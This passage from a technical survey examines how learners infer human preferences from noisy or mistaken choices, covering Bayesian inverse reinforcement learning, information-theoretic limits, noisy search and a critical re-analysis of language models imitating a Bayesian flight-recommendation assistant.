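All the learners described so far apply one error model to every choice. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, instead estimate how reliable each observed action is. Their method is meant for data in which most behaviour is close to optimal and a small part is badly wrong, such as the routes of a taxi fleet that includes a few novices and a few drivers who take detours to raise the fare. They call these rare, large errors *sparse noise*.

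Zheng and colleagues start from the Boltzmann likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir, which uses a single rationality coefficient for all actions, and instead give each action its own coefficient between 0 and 1. An action with a coefficient near 0 is nearly random, so it has little influence on the inferred rewards. This makes inference difficult because the learner has to estimate both the rewards and the coefficients, and it could discount every action that doesn't fit its estimated rewards by assigning it a low coefficient.

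The prior prevents this. The researchers write each coefficient as e<sup>−γ²</sup> and put a Laplace distribution on γ, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps most coefficients close to 1, and the tails let a few fall almost to 0 without much penalty. A Gaussian prior has thinner tails, so it resists large values of γ and leaves a bad action with some influence. The algorithm then alternates between two steps until the answers settle:

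1. Given the current rewards, estimate how reliable each action is.
2. Given those reliabilities, re-estimate the rewards, with unreliable actions counting for less.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated agents crossing grids with randomly assigned costs. They made 10% of the routes highly erratic (with coefficients averaging 0.1) and the rest fairly reliable (averaging 0.9), and the algorithm estimated one coefficient per route. It recovered the rewards more accurately than both the original Bayesian method and a version with a Gaussian prior, and it was better at identifying the erratic routes. The test favoured the algorithm because the simulated errors came from the same family of models that it assumes, and the researchers had tuned its settings carefully.

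The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips over about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. In the training data, 10% of the trips were either obvious detours or journeys without a passenger. The new method predicted the routes of occupied taxis in held-out data better than the other two. But the driver of an empty taxi is looking for a fare, which is a different goal and not a random error. The test therefore shows that the method can set aside a minority of trips that don't fit, whatever the reason. This works only while those trips are a minority, because the method measures reliability against the rewards that explain most of the data.

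Estimating reliability separately for each route has an advantage over the simple mixture, which treats every choice as an independent draw. If a driver goes wrong repeatedly, each bad turn is evidence that his other turns are unreliable too.

### One best guess or the whole posterior?

A best-guess learner and a Bayesian learner can act differently when evidence is limited, even if they use the same noise-aware likelihood. The best-guess learner acts as if the most probable reward function were true, as Liu and colleagues' algorithm does at the end. The Bayesian learner recommends the option with the highest expected reward under its posterior, as does the recommender system in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019). When rewards are linear in the unknown weights, this is the same as acting on the average reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues' learner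 does.

Suppose a best-guess learner and a Bayesian learner must each decide which offers to accept for the traveller, and both use the constant-error likelihood with ε = 20%. An offer at price p is worth v − p to her, so the best-guess learner accepts any price below its best guess of v, and the Bayesian learner accepts any price below its posterior mean of v.

| Answers so far | Best guess of v | Posterior average of v |
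|---|---|---|
| Three | $30 | $34 |
| Four | $30 or $50 (tie) | $45 |
| Five | $50 | $54 |

After three answers, both learners would wrongly turn down a $40 offer. After four, the Bayesian learner accepts it, but the best-guess learner has to break a tie and refuses again if it picks $30. After five, the best guess is exactly right, and the Bayesian learner would overpay slightly on an offer of $52. The Bayesian learner was also lucky here, because its average before any answers happened to be the true value, $50. Its advantage comes from hedging, which helps on average if the prior is reasonable, but not in every case.

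The gap closes as answers accumulate. Suppose the traveller answers the $40 question 20 times and the $60 question 20 times, with four errors in each set. The true value conflicts with 8 of the answers, and every other value conflicts with 20. The other four values together have a probability of about one in four million, so the two learners make the same decisions.

This takes longer with more candidates. Five choices among flights can leave several of the 624 reward functions tied for the fewest mismatches, and a best-guess learner must pick one arbitrarily. A learner can also use the posterior, but not a single guess, to decide which of the tied functions the next question should distinguish.

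Large reward models can't keep exact probabilities for every possible reward function, so Christiano and colleagues instead trained several networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised outputs. They asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks choosing questions this way made performance worse.

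## How much random error leaves anything to learn?

Under the constant-error model, a choice carries information about a person's preferences only if the probability of picking the best of k options, 1 − ε, differs from the probability of picking each of the others, ε/(k − 1). The two are equal when

$$1-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\varepsilon=\frac{k-1}{k}$$

This limit is 50% for two options, 67% for three and 90% for ten. At the limit, the person picks each of the k options with probability 1/k, whatever she prefers. People with opposite preferences then produce the same distribution of choices, so no learner can tell them apart.

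The limit is 100% for any number of options when expressed as a replacement rate, the share of choices replaced by random draws, so some information remains unless every choice is replaced.

Above the limit, the person picks the best option less often than any other. With three flights and an error rate of 80%, she takes the best flight 20% of the time and each of the other two 40% of the time. A learner given the correct error rate can still learn from her. Each mismatch now multiplies a reward function's weight by 2, so the learner gives the most weight to the functions that disagree with her most often. A learner that assumes an error rate of 20% multiplies the weight by 0.125 instead, and more data increases its confidence in the wrong answer.

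With two options, the data alone can't show whether a person's error rate is above or below the limit. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) points out that an error rate above one half gives equally good evidence for the opposite conclusion. A traveller who errs on 70% of pairs makes the same choices as one with opposite tastes who errs on 30%. With three or more options, a learner can tell the two cases apart by offering the same set repeatedly. One option will stand out as the most common choice if the error rate is below the limit, or as the rarest if it is above.

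### How much one choice can reveal

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If each of k options is equally likely to be the person's favourite, the learner is missing log<sub>2</sub> k bits. After seeing her choice, it still doesn't know whether the choice was a mistake, which accounts for H(ε) bits. If it was a mistake, any of the other k − 1 options could be the favourite, which adds ε log<sub>2</sub>(k − 1) bits on average. The choice supplied the rest:

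$$I=\log_2 k-H(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log_2(k-1)$$

$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Under the constant-error model, this is the most information a choice can provide. A choice provides less if the learner already assigns one option a higher probability of being the favourite.

The last column of the table applies the formula to the flight task of Qiu and colleagues. Of their 624 reward functions, 80 are twice another one and so predict the same choices, which leaves 544 that choices can distinguish. Identifying one of 544 equally likely candidates takes about 9.1 bits.

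| Error rate | Bits per choice, two options | Bits per choice, three options | Fewest three-option choices to identify one of 544 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.58 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.02 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 23 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 43 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.08 | 107 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 649 |
| 67% | 0.08 | 0 | No number is enough |

A real learner needs more choices than this, because three flights rarely split the remaining candidates evenly. Close to the limit, the information in each choice shrinks in proportion to the square of the distance from that limit, so halving the distance leaves about a quarter of the information.

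Engineers use the same formula to rate brain–computer interfaces, which let people select letters or commands by brain activity. According to *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, the formula assumes that errors spread evenly over the other options and can give unexpected results when they don't. It also gives a positive value for accuracy below chance, as in the lower rows of the two-option column. In the four-option test described in *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, the researchers set the value to zero whenever accuracy was 25% or less because they did not consider such information useful for comparing conditions.

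### Repeating one question

The simplest way to overcome random error is to ask the same two-option question many times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority is wrong after n independent answers:

$$P(\text{majority wrong})\le e^{-n(1-2\varepsilon)^2/2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n shows that 5.99/(1 − 2ε)² answers are enough for 95% certainty, though fewer than half as many will usually do.

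The learner can do better still by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) proves a bound on the average number of answers this takes. For 95% certainty, the learner needs a lead of two answers when ε is 10%, four at 30%, eight at 40% and fifteen at 45%.

| Error rate | Upper bound for a majority vote | Answers a majority vote needs | Average when stopping early (at most) |
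|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 38 | about 15 | 10 |
| 40% | 150 | about 65 | 40 |
| 45% | 600 | about 270 | 150 |

All these figures apply only if the random error in each answer is independent of the errors in the others. If the traveller remembers her last answer and repeats it, asking again provides no new information about her preferences.

### Choosing among many candidates

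Angluin and Laird studied the same problem for a learner with a list of N candidate rules. One of their examples is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which gave the wrong result. Each label, here an inspection result, is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. For preferences, each candidate reward function is a rule that predicts which of two options a person will choose.

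Suppose a wrong rule differs from the true one on a share d of examples. It disagrees with a label either when the two rules differ and the label is right, or when they agree and the label is wrong:

$$d(1-\varepsilon)+(1-d)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+d(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The true rule disagrees with a share ε of the labels. The gap between them is d(1 − 2ε), which is positive for any error rate below 50%, so enough data will reveal the true rule. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every rule on the list gives a sufficient number of examples:

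$$m\ge\frac{2}{d^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The chosen rule then differs from the true one on less than a share d of examples, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 544 candidates, a tolerance of 10% (d = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), about 3,100 comparisons are enough at an error rate of 10%, 12,500 at 30% and 200,000 at 45%. These figures are loose upper bounds, and doubling the number of candidates raises them by only 7%. Without errors, 93 comparisons are enough, by a simpler argument. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/d instead of 1/d².

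The learner doesn't need to know the error rate, ε, in advance, only that it is below 50%. No rule is expected to disagree with the examples at a rate below ε, so the lowest observed disagreement rate is an estimate of ε. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a ceiling of 1/4 on ε and raises it to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing more examples each time, until the best rule's disagreement rate is safely below the ceiling.

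An average error rate below 50% isn't enough to learn the true rule if some questions are harder than others. In a counterexample from Angluin and Laird, people err 60% of the time on one kind of question, which makes up 10% of the total, and 48% of the time on the rest. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of their answers, but a rule that gives the opposite answer on the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore pick the wrong one, even with unlimited data.

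The errors must also be random. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li on errors that an adversary picks to do the most damage. For a wide range of problems, no learner can reliably get within 10% of the true rule if the adversary controls 10% of the examples.

Like calculating the Houtman–Maks index, finding the best rule can take too much computation when the list is long. Angluin and Laird prove that the task is NP-complete (no known method solves every case efficiently) even for a very simple family of logical rules.

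### Choosing better questions

A learner that picks its own questions needs far fewer. Suppose it has to find, to the nearest dollar, how much the traveller would pay to save an hour, and the answer lies within a $100 range. If she never makes a mistake, a binary search takes seven questions.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares a search with errors to sending a message over a noisy line. The unknown value is the message, and each question is one use of the line. A two-option answer carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits, so finding one of n values takes about

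$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(\varepsilon)}$$

questions on average when n is large. The learner can come close to this by always asking about the median of its posterior, so that it considers yes and no equally likely. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this strategy to Horstein, who devised it for sending a number over a noisy channel.

At a 20% error rate, the formula gives about 24 questions for the traveller. This count excludes the extra questions the learner needs to be confident in its answer. Gu and Xu give an upper bound for an algorithm that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974, and for 95% certainty it comes to 47 questions on average.

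Repeating each of the seven binary-search questions and taking a majority vote would require more answers. Every majority vote has to be right, so each question needs 13 answers to keep the total chance of failure below 5%, or 91 answers in all. The difference grows for longer searches, because each question must also be repeated more times. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* reports a conjecture that no method based on repetition can avoid needing these extra answers.

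The proofs need care because each question depends on the earlier answers. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found that Ben-Or and Hassidim had overlooked this in a 2008 proof. Ben-Or and Hassidim had selected a group of questions by position and treated the answers as independent, although earlier answers helped determine which positions came up. Dereniowski and colleagues reached the same leading term with a different algorithm and a simpler proof.

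### Learning without an error model

The results so far assume a fixed error rate, but the *maximum score estimator*, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975, doesn't. For choices between two options, it picks the feature weights that correctly predict the most choices. This is the same fewest-mismatches rule, applied to a continuous range of weights instead of a list.

Manski's model adds a random error to the reward difference between the options and assumes only that the error's median is zero, whatever the options' features. The person therefore picks the better option at least half the time on every question. Her error rate can be 2% on easy questions and 49% on hard ones, and the learner doesn't have to know how it varies. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) explains that, to determine the weights exactly, Manski also required a feature that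 varies continuously over a wide range. Price can meet this requirement, but a number of stops that is always one or two can't.

The method recovers the weights only up to scale. It can show that an hour is worth $50 to the traveller, but not how strongly she cares about time and money overall.

Its error also shrinks slowly as data is added. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that the error falls with the cube root of the number of choices, whereas the error of standard methods falls with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) explains that convergence is slow because the score is a step function. A small change in the weights alters the score only if it reverses the prediction for some observed choice, and few choices are close enough to indifference for that to happen.

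Horowitz's 1992 version replaces the steps with a smooth curve. According to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020), this version's error can shrink in proportion to n<sup>−2/5</sup>, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data. Horowitz also showed that no method can reach the square-root rate in every case that Manski's assumptions allow.

Stronger assumptions can restore the faster rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, prove this for a method that replaces the step function with a smooth, strictly concave one. They require that the probability of a choice depends only on the reward difference, and they restrict how the features vary together. Normally distributed features centred on zero meet this restriction. They allow the logistic function, which turns the method into fitting a two-option Boltzmann model. Under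 their conditions, a Boltzmann learner finds the right relative weights even if the person's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

### When mistakes carry information

Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one she prefers, but not by how much. If she sometimes picks the worse one, a Boltzmann learner given β can estimate the reward gap from how often she does, as with the repeated $40 offer.

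This estimate is imprecise when mistakes are too rare or too common. The table gives the approximate number of repeated choices a learner needs to estimate a fixed gap with a standard error of 20%.

| Error rate | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 525 |
| 1% | 120 |
| 8% | 57 |
| 27% | 127 |
| 45% | 2,500 |

The best error rate for this purpose is about 8%. For learning only which option she prefers, the best rate is zero.

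Choices made under uncertainty about the facts can also reveal how strong a person's preferences are, even if the person makes no random errors. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. One number, c, describes the doctor's preferences. It is the loss from treating a healthy patient, on a scale where this loss and the loss from missing a heart attack add up to 1. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats at 20% or above therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

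If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could infer c from them. Decisions about patients whose probabilities are close to c narrow it down. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can estimate c to within w, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,w}$$

decisions, where p<sub>c</sub> is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p<sub>c</sub> is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no algorithm can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case. When there is no uncertainty, p<sub>c</sub> is zero, and no amount of data is enough.

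The same formula holds for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, if the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses. If the learner has to work that out too, the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/w² instead of 1/w, and the proof requires an extra smoothness condition.

These results don't cover random slips. A doctor who treats a patient at 30% risk and later learns that the patient was healthy still made the best decision given what the doctor knew. Laidlaw and Russell's deterministic learner searches for a threshold that fits every decision, so one careless decision could leave no threshold that fits. They chose this approach because, they argue, doctors don't randomly fail to treat obvious heart attacks, and noise models can't represent systematic errors such as ignoring evidence.

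People also choose badly while they are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. They ask what an observer can infer from her choices under two models of how she learns.

In the first model, the viewer's average loss from not picking the best genre shrinks to zero. The observer can find her favourite by assuming it's the genre she watched last. With rewards between 0 and 1, this strategy's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But the observer may never learn her other preferences. If she only ever watches thrillers, she may like only thrillers or like every genre equally. No algorithm can distinguish these cases, so every algorithm's total error in estimating her rewards grows in proportion to the number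 of choices.

In the other model, she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own tastes that become accurate over time. She keeps making mistakes, so the observer can again work out the reward gaps from how often she picks each genre. The gap between two genres is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares, divided by β. If she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, then with β = 1 thrillers are 0.69 ahead of comedies and comedies are 1.10 ahead of dramas. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error falls towards zero even though her early choices reflect mistaken estimates. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor.

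The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens when the viewer rarely chooses some genre. A viewer with a high β who dislikes dramas almost never picks one, so the observer has little evidence of how much she dislikes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also doubt that the Boltzmann model describes human limitations well, because someone who followed it perfectly would have to know the exact reward of every option.

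## What happened when learners faced the same simulated user at rising error rates?

Qiu and colleagues tested four learners on the same simulated travellers while increasing how often the travellers erred. A language model trained to imitate an exact Bayesian learner handled the errors better than that learner did. The researchers concluded that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models, which follow explicit rules. But their symbolic model was deterministic, and they didn't test an exact learner that expects mistakes.

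### The four learners without errors

Each conversation has five rounds. In each round, the learner sees three flights and recommends one, and the traveller then reveals which flight she chose. Departure time, duration and price can each take 11 evenly spaced values, and the number of stops can take three. After every round, the researchers measure the learner's accuracy on 100 held-out sets of flights, averaged over all 624 travellers.

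The first learner is the deterministic Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities for all 624 reward functions. The other three are versions of Gemma 2 9B, a language model Google released in 2024. One is the original, and the other two are copies that the researchers trained further on 6,240 conversations, ten per traveller. The recommendation in one copy's conversations was always the flight the traveller went on to choose, while in the other's it was the Bayesian Assistant's guess.

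| Learner | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma trained on the true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Original Gemma | 37% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so the original Gemma learned almost nothing from the choices. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers extended the conversation to 30 rounds or prompted it to reason step by step. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained language models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule does badly here because the simulated travellers are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

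Gemma learned more from the Assistant's guesses than from the true choices, even though about 40% of the guesses were wrong. This is probably because the true choice is often unpredictable early in a conversation, so the model is trained on answers it can't infer from the evidence it has. From the second round on, the Assistant's guess depends on what the traveller has already chosen, so the model can learn the rule behind it.

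Qiu and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that any wrong recommendations help by keeping the model from memorising its training data. They trained another copy of Gemma on the true choices but replaced 40% of the recommendations with a random wrong flight. This copy reached only 45% after five rounds. With three options, a label that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.21 bits of information, compared with 1.58 for a label that is always right, so the copy had much less to learn from.

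In this control, the errors were in the recommendations that Gemma learned to copy. The result shows that random errors are a poor substitute for the Assistant's informed guesses. It doesn't show how training affects a model's tolerance of travellers' mistakes, because the travellers made none in training or in the test.

### The test with errors

The researchers then gave the travellers an error rate between 0% and 100%. They tested the same four learners without training any of them on these error-prone travellers.

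Accuracy fell for all four learners as the error rate rose. The Assistant was the most accurate when travellers made no mistakes, but the Gemma trained on its guesses was more robust than the other three at error rates from 10% to 60%. Qiu and colleagues plot the accuracies at each error rate but don't give the exact figures.

No learner could have avoided the decline. Identifying a traveller's reward function takes about 9.1 bits of information. Under the constant-error model, five choices among three flights provide at most 7.9 bits without errors, 5.1 at an error rate of 10%, 2.0 at 30% and 0.07 at 60%. Because the choices reveal almost nothing about the traveller at 60%, a learner can't outperform others at that rate by inferring her preferences much better.

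Above the 67% limit, an exact learner that knew the error rate could learn again. At 100%, the chosen flight is never the best, so each choice rules out one flight and provides up to 0.58 bits, nearly as much as a choice at an error rate of 20%. The learner's accuracy would therefore fall until the error rate reached 67% and then rise. The Assistant can't learn from choices above the limit because it always treats the chosen flight as the best.

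### How much one or three random choices cost the Assistant

In a similar test reported by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the Assistant's fifth-round recommendation was the traveller's true favourite 81% of the time when all her choices were correct, 68% when one was random and 42% when three were.

The Assistant makes its fifth recommendation before it sees the fifth choice, so it has only four choices to go on. If all the random choices are among those four, they make up a quarter of its evidence in the first noisy condition, rather than a fifth, and three-quarters in the second, rather than three-fifths.

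The accuracies also give a rough estimate of how much each mistake lowers accuracy. Suppose a random choice is the best flight a third of the time, and accuracy stays at 81% in those cases. For overall accuracy to fall to 68%, it must be about 62% when the choice is mistaken. A similar calculation for three random choices gives an accuracy of about 34% when two or three of the four choices are mistaken, which is no better than guessing.

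One mistake therefore lowers the Assistant's performance by about 19 percentage points, and a second removes most of its remaining advantage over guessing. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the surviving reward functions tended to resemble the true one after one mistake but not after two.

If errors are independent, the Assistant's estimated accuracy is about 73% at a 10% error rate and 57% at a 30% error rate. If the random choices never land on the best flight, the estimates rise to about 76% and 66%. Either way, a 10% error rate would erase most or all of the Assistant's five-point lead over the Gemma trained on its guesses, which fits the plot by Qiu and colleagues.

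Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how often the three versions of Gemma made the same recommendation as the Assistant. The table shows their results. The figures for the noisy conditions are approximate and were calculated from the odds ratios in their regression.

| | No random choices | One random choice | Three random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the Assistant** | 81% | 68% | 42% |
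| **Agreement with the Assistant** | | | |
| Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses | 84% | about 86% | about 77% |
| Gemma trained on the true choices | 69% | about 64% | about 59% |
| Original Gemma | about 35% | about 37% | about 38% |

A model can agree with the Assistant often and still be inaccurate, because the Assistant is often wrong. With three random choices, only 42% of the Assistant's recommendations are right, but the Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses still matches about 77% of them. This Gemma can be right in at most 65% of cases, even if it is right every time it disagrees with the Assistant. With one random choice, Gemma's accuracy must be within about 14 points of the Assistant's 68%.

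Gemma could beat the Assistant within these limits, but they don't show that it does. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that all the models lose accuracy when choices are noisy. They don't report that any model overtakes the Assistant, so their study doesn't independently confirm Qiu and colleagues' result.

### Which likelihood did the second study use?

Qiu and colleagues state that their Assistant's likelihood is deterministic. Tsvilodub and colleagues define each choice as the option that strictly maximises the traveller's utility. Their formulas include a rationality coefficient, but it governs how the Assistant turns its beliefs into a recommendation. They give no error term for the likelihood, which suggests that this Assistant's likelihood is deterministic too.

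Noisy choices should usually make a deterministic learner concentrate its probability on fewer reward functions, because contradictory choices tend to rule more of them out. If the choices were completely random, each reward function would match a given choice about a third of the time, and only about eight of the 624 would remain after four choices on average. This doesn't fit easily with Tsvilodub and colleagues' statement that noisy choices give the Assistant "flatter beliefs", meaning that it spreads probability more evenly.

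The beliefs could be flatter because the program resets to its prior when the list is empty. After a reset, all preferences cancel out in the average reward function, so every flight looks equally good. If the Assistant then picks at random, Gemma can match it only a third of the time. Their overall agreement is 77%, so the Assistant can be picking at random in no more than about a third of conversations. The beliefs could instead be flatter because the program's likelihood allows for some error that the formulas don't show.

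### The missing comparison

Making the Assistant noise-aware would only require replacing its likelihood with that of the constant-error model. With 624 reward functions and five choices, the calculation would still be trivial.

Part of the result is predictable. Suppose the learner knows the true error rate, starts with equal probabilities for the 624 travellers, and recommends the flight most likely to be best. Among travellers who would make the same choices, its posterior gives the exact share for whom each flight is best, so no other method using those choices can be more accurate on average. Gemma could beat this learner in a particular sample only by luck.

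The experiment therefore shows only that one language model tolerated random error better than one deterministic symbolic learner, not that language models in general tolerate it better than symbolic ones. Qiu and colleagues also base the general claim on tests with human users, but the symbolic model in those tests was again the deterministic Assistant.

The best possible learner would also recommend the flight most likely to be the traveller's favourite, whereas the Assistant recommends the one with the highest average reward. These can differ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the traveller prefers flight A to flight B by 0.1 and a 40% chance that she prefers B by 0.5. B has the higher average reward, but A is more likely to be her favourite. The Assistant may therefore fall slightly short of the highest possible accuracy even without errors, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as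 an upper bound for any system.

The importance of the likelihood is easier to see in an example small enough to work out exactly. A traveller values an hour at $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90, with equal probability. She says whether she would pay each of four prices, $20, $40, $60 and $80, to save an hour, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Two learners then predict her true answer for one of these prices, picked at random. The deterministic learner returns to its prior if no value fits all her answers, while the noise-aware learner is given the error rate.

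| | Deterministic learner | Noise-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Each question asked once | 81% | 85% |
| Each question asked five times | 70% | At least 94% |

With four answers, the two learners are only four points apart. With 20 answers, the deterministic learner almost always finds a contradiction and reverts to its prior, so the extra answers make it less accurate. The noise-aware learner is at least as accurate as a majority vote on each question, which is right 94% of the time. This suggests five rounds of flights may be too few to show the full benefit of allowing for mistakes.

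### What a rerun would settle

A rerun should include two noise-aware learners, one that knows the true error rate and another that assumes, say, 20% throughout. The first would show how close each version of Gemma comes to the best achievable accuracy. The second is a fairer comparison, because Gemma wasn't given the travellers' error rate either.

If the learner with the fixed assumption beat Gemma across the 10–60% range, the deterministic likelihood would be enough to explain why the Assistant fell behind. If Gemma scored between the two exact learners, its training would have made it somewhat tolerant of errors, but less so than a small change to the formula would. If Gemma beat the learner with the fixed assumption at some error rates, it might be adjusting to how consistent each traveller seems. That would be an advantage, though an exact learner could also infer the error rate along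 with the preferences.

The rerun could also include training a new copy of Gemma on the noise-aware learner's guesses, using conversations in which travellers make mistakes. Comparing the new copy with the existing one would show whether a better teacher makes Gemma more robust.

Existing studies come close to this but don't answer the question. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven language models, without any extra training, with exact Bayesian learners that do allow for randomness. In one task, the models watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. The exact learner's estimate was

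$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{1+\text{heads so far}}{2+\text{flips so far}}$$

The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings from one of four types of user, each with its own typical ratings. They again fell short of the exact learner, but that learner knew the full distribution of ratings for each type, whereas the models received only the averages.

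These results make it unlikely that language models handle random evidence well by default. But Samanta and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families that had no training in Bayesian updating, so the results don't show how an imitator like the trained Gemma would compare. All the models in these studies are also much less capable than the best ones now available.

### Why might an imitator outlast its teacher?

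The simplest explanation is that Gemma copies the Assistant's typical behaviour but not its strict elimination rule. A neural network doesn't keep a list of the reward functions that remain possible unless it learns to. A mistaken choice may shift Gemma's recommendation without cancelling the influence of the other choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how the Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses combines choices by restricting which parts of the conversation it could use. When it could combine the earlier choices only at the final recommendation, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 68%. When it had to pass information from one round to the next, agreement fell to 56%. This suggests that Gemma relies more on rereading the whole conversation than on updating a running belief.

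Rereading alone wouldn't protect a learner from the user's mistakes, because a deterministic learner that considers all the choices at once still gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with one of them. Gemma would also have to lower a reward function's probability after each conflict without ruling it out. The evidence that it does this is mixed. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated Gemma's beliefs from its internal activity and found that they were more concentrated than the Assistant's when choices were noisy. They suspect this is a side effect of their measurement method, which they had calibrated only on error-free conversations.

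Gemma may also have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the traveller. In the earlier example with three flights, A is slow and cheap, B is fast and expensive, and C lies roughly between them. The flight task's five possible weights for duration and five for price give 24 reward functions, excluding complete indifference. C is the best flight under only two of them. A learner that knows nothing about the traveller can therefore be right 46% of the time by recommending A, compared with 33% for a random recommendation.

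The Assistant doesn't use this shortcut when it has no information about the traveller, because its average reward function is then zero and all three flights tie. But once it has some evidence, it tends to guess flights with more extreme features. A model that imitates those guesses could learn to avoid middling flights, which would still help when the traveller's choices were too noisy to be informative. Nobody seems to have tested whether Gemma does this. Researchers could check its recommendations before the traveller's first choice, or after several random ones.

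Weak learning can also look like robustness. The original Gemma has little accuracy to lose because it hardly uses the choices. The Gemma trained on the Assistant's guesses clearly uses them, but if it gives each choice less weight than the Assistant does, a mistake will reduce its accuracy less. It would then also be less accurate when there are no mistakes, and it does score five points lower than the Assistant in that case.

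Imitation doesn't always remove a teacher's brittleness. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a language model to imitate a Bayesian teacher on several tasks. In a word-guessing game, the model wrote out which words were still possible after each clue. In about 2% of games, it mistakenly dropped the secret word from the list, then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The clues were all correct, so the error was the model's own, but the result was the same as when a deterministic learner eliminates the true reward function. The teacher's examples never included such an error, so the model had no example of how to recover.

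The same study used a noise-aware teacher for film recommendations. Its simulated users compared pairs of films and never made mistakes, but the teacher assumed a Boltzmann model with β = 10 because its method couldn't handle likelihoods of zero. Under that model, a second answer about the same pair can be informative, so the teacher sometimes repeated questions, but this wasted only about 6% of its questions. Li, Chang and Garcia didn't test the teacher or its student on users who do make mistakes, for whom allowing for errors should help.

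### Earlier evidence from market research

Market researchers encountered the same weakness well before these experiments with language models. In *choice-based conjoint analysis*, they show people several versions of a product and ask which one they would choose. They then estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. These amounts, called *partworths*, play the same role as the weights in a reward function.

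Toubia, Hauser and Simester developed a *polyhedral* method that adapts the questions to each person. It starts with all the partworths that the researchers consider possible, which form a region in a space with one dimension per feature. Each choice rules out the partworths under which another product would have been better. The method then designs the next question to shrink the remaining region as quickly as possible.

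This works like the Bayesian Assistant's elimination rule, applied to a continuous range of preferences. But a mistake can also do damage in a new way, because each answer affects what the learner asks next. Suppose a learner is estimating the value someone puts on an hour, which lies between $0 and $100 and is really $80. It asks about $50, and she refuses by mistake. From then on it asks only about prices below $50. She correctly accepts every one of them, but those answers can't correct the error because they only move the estimate up towards $50.

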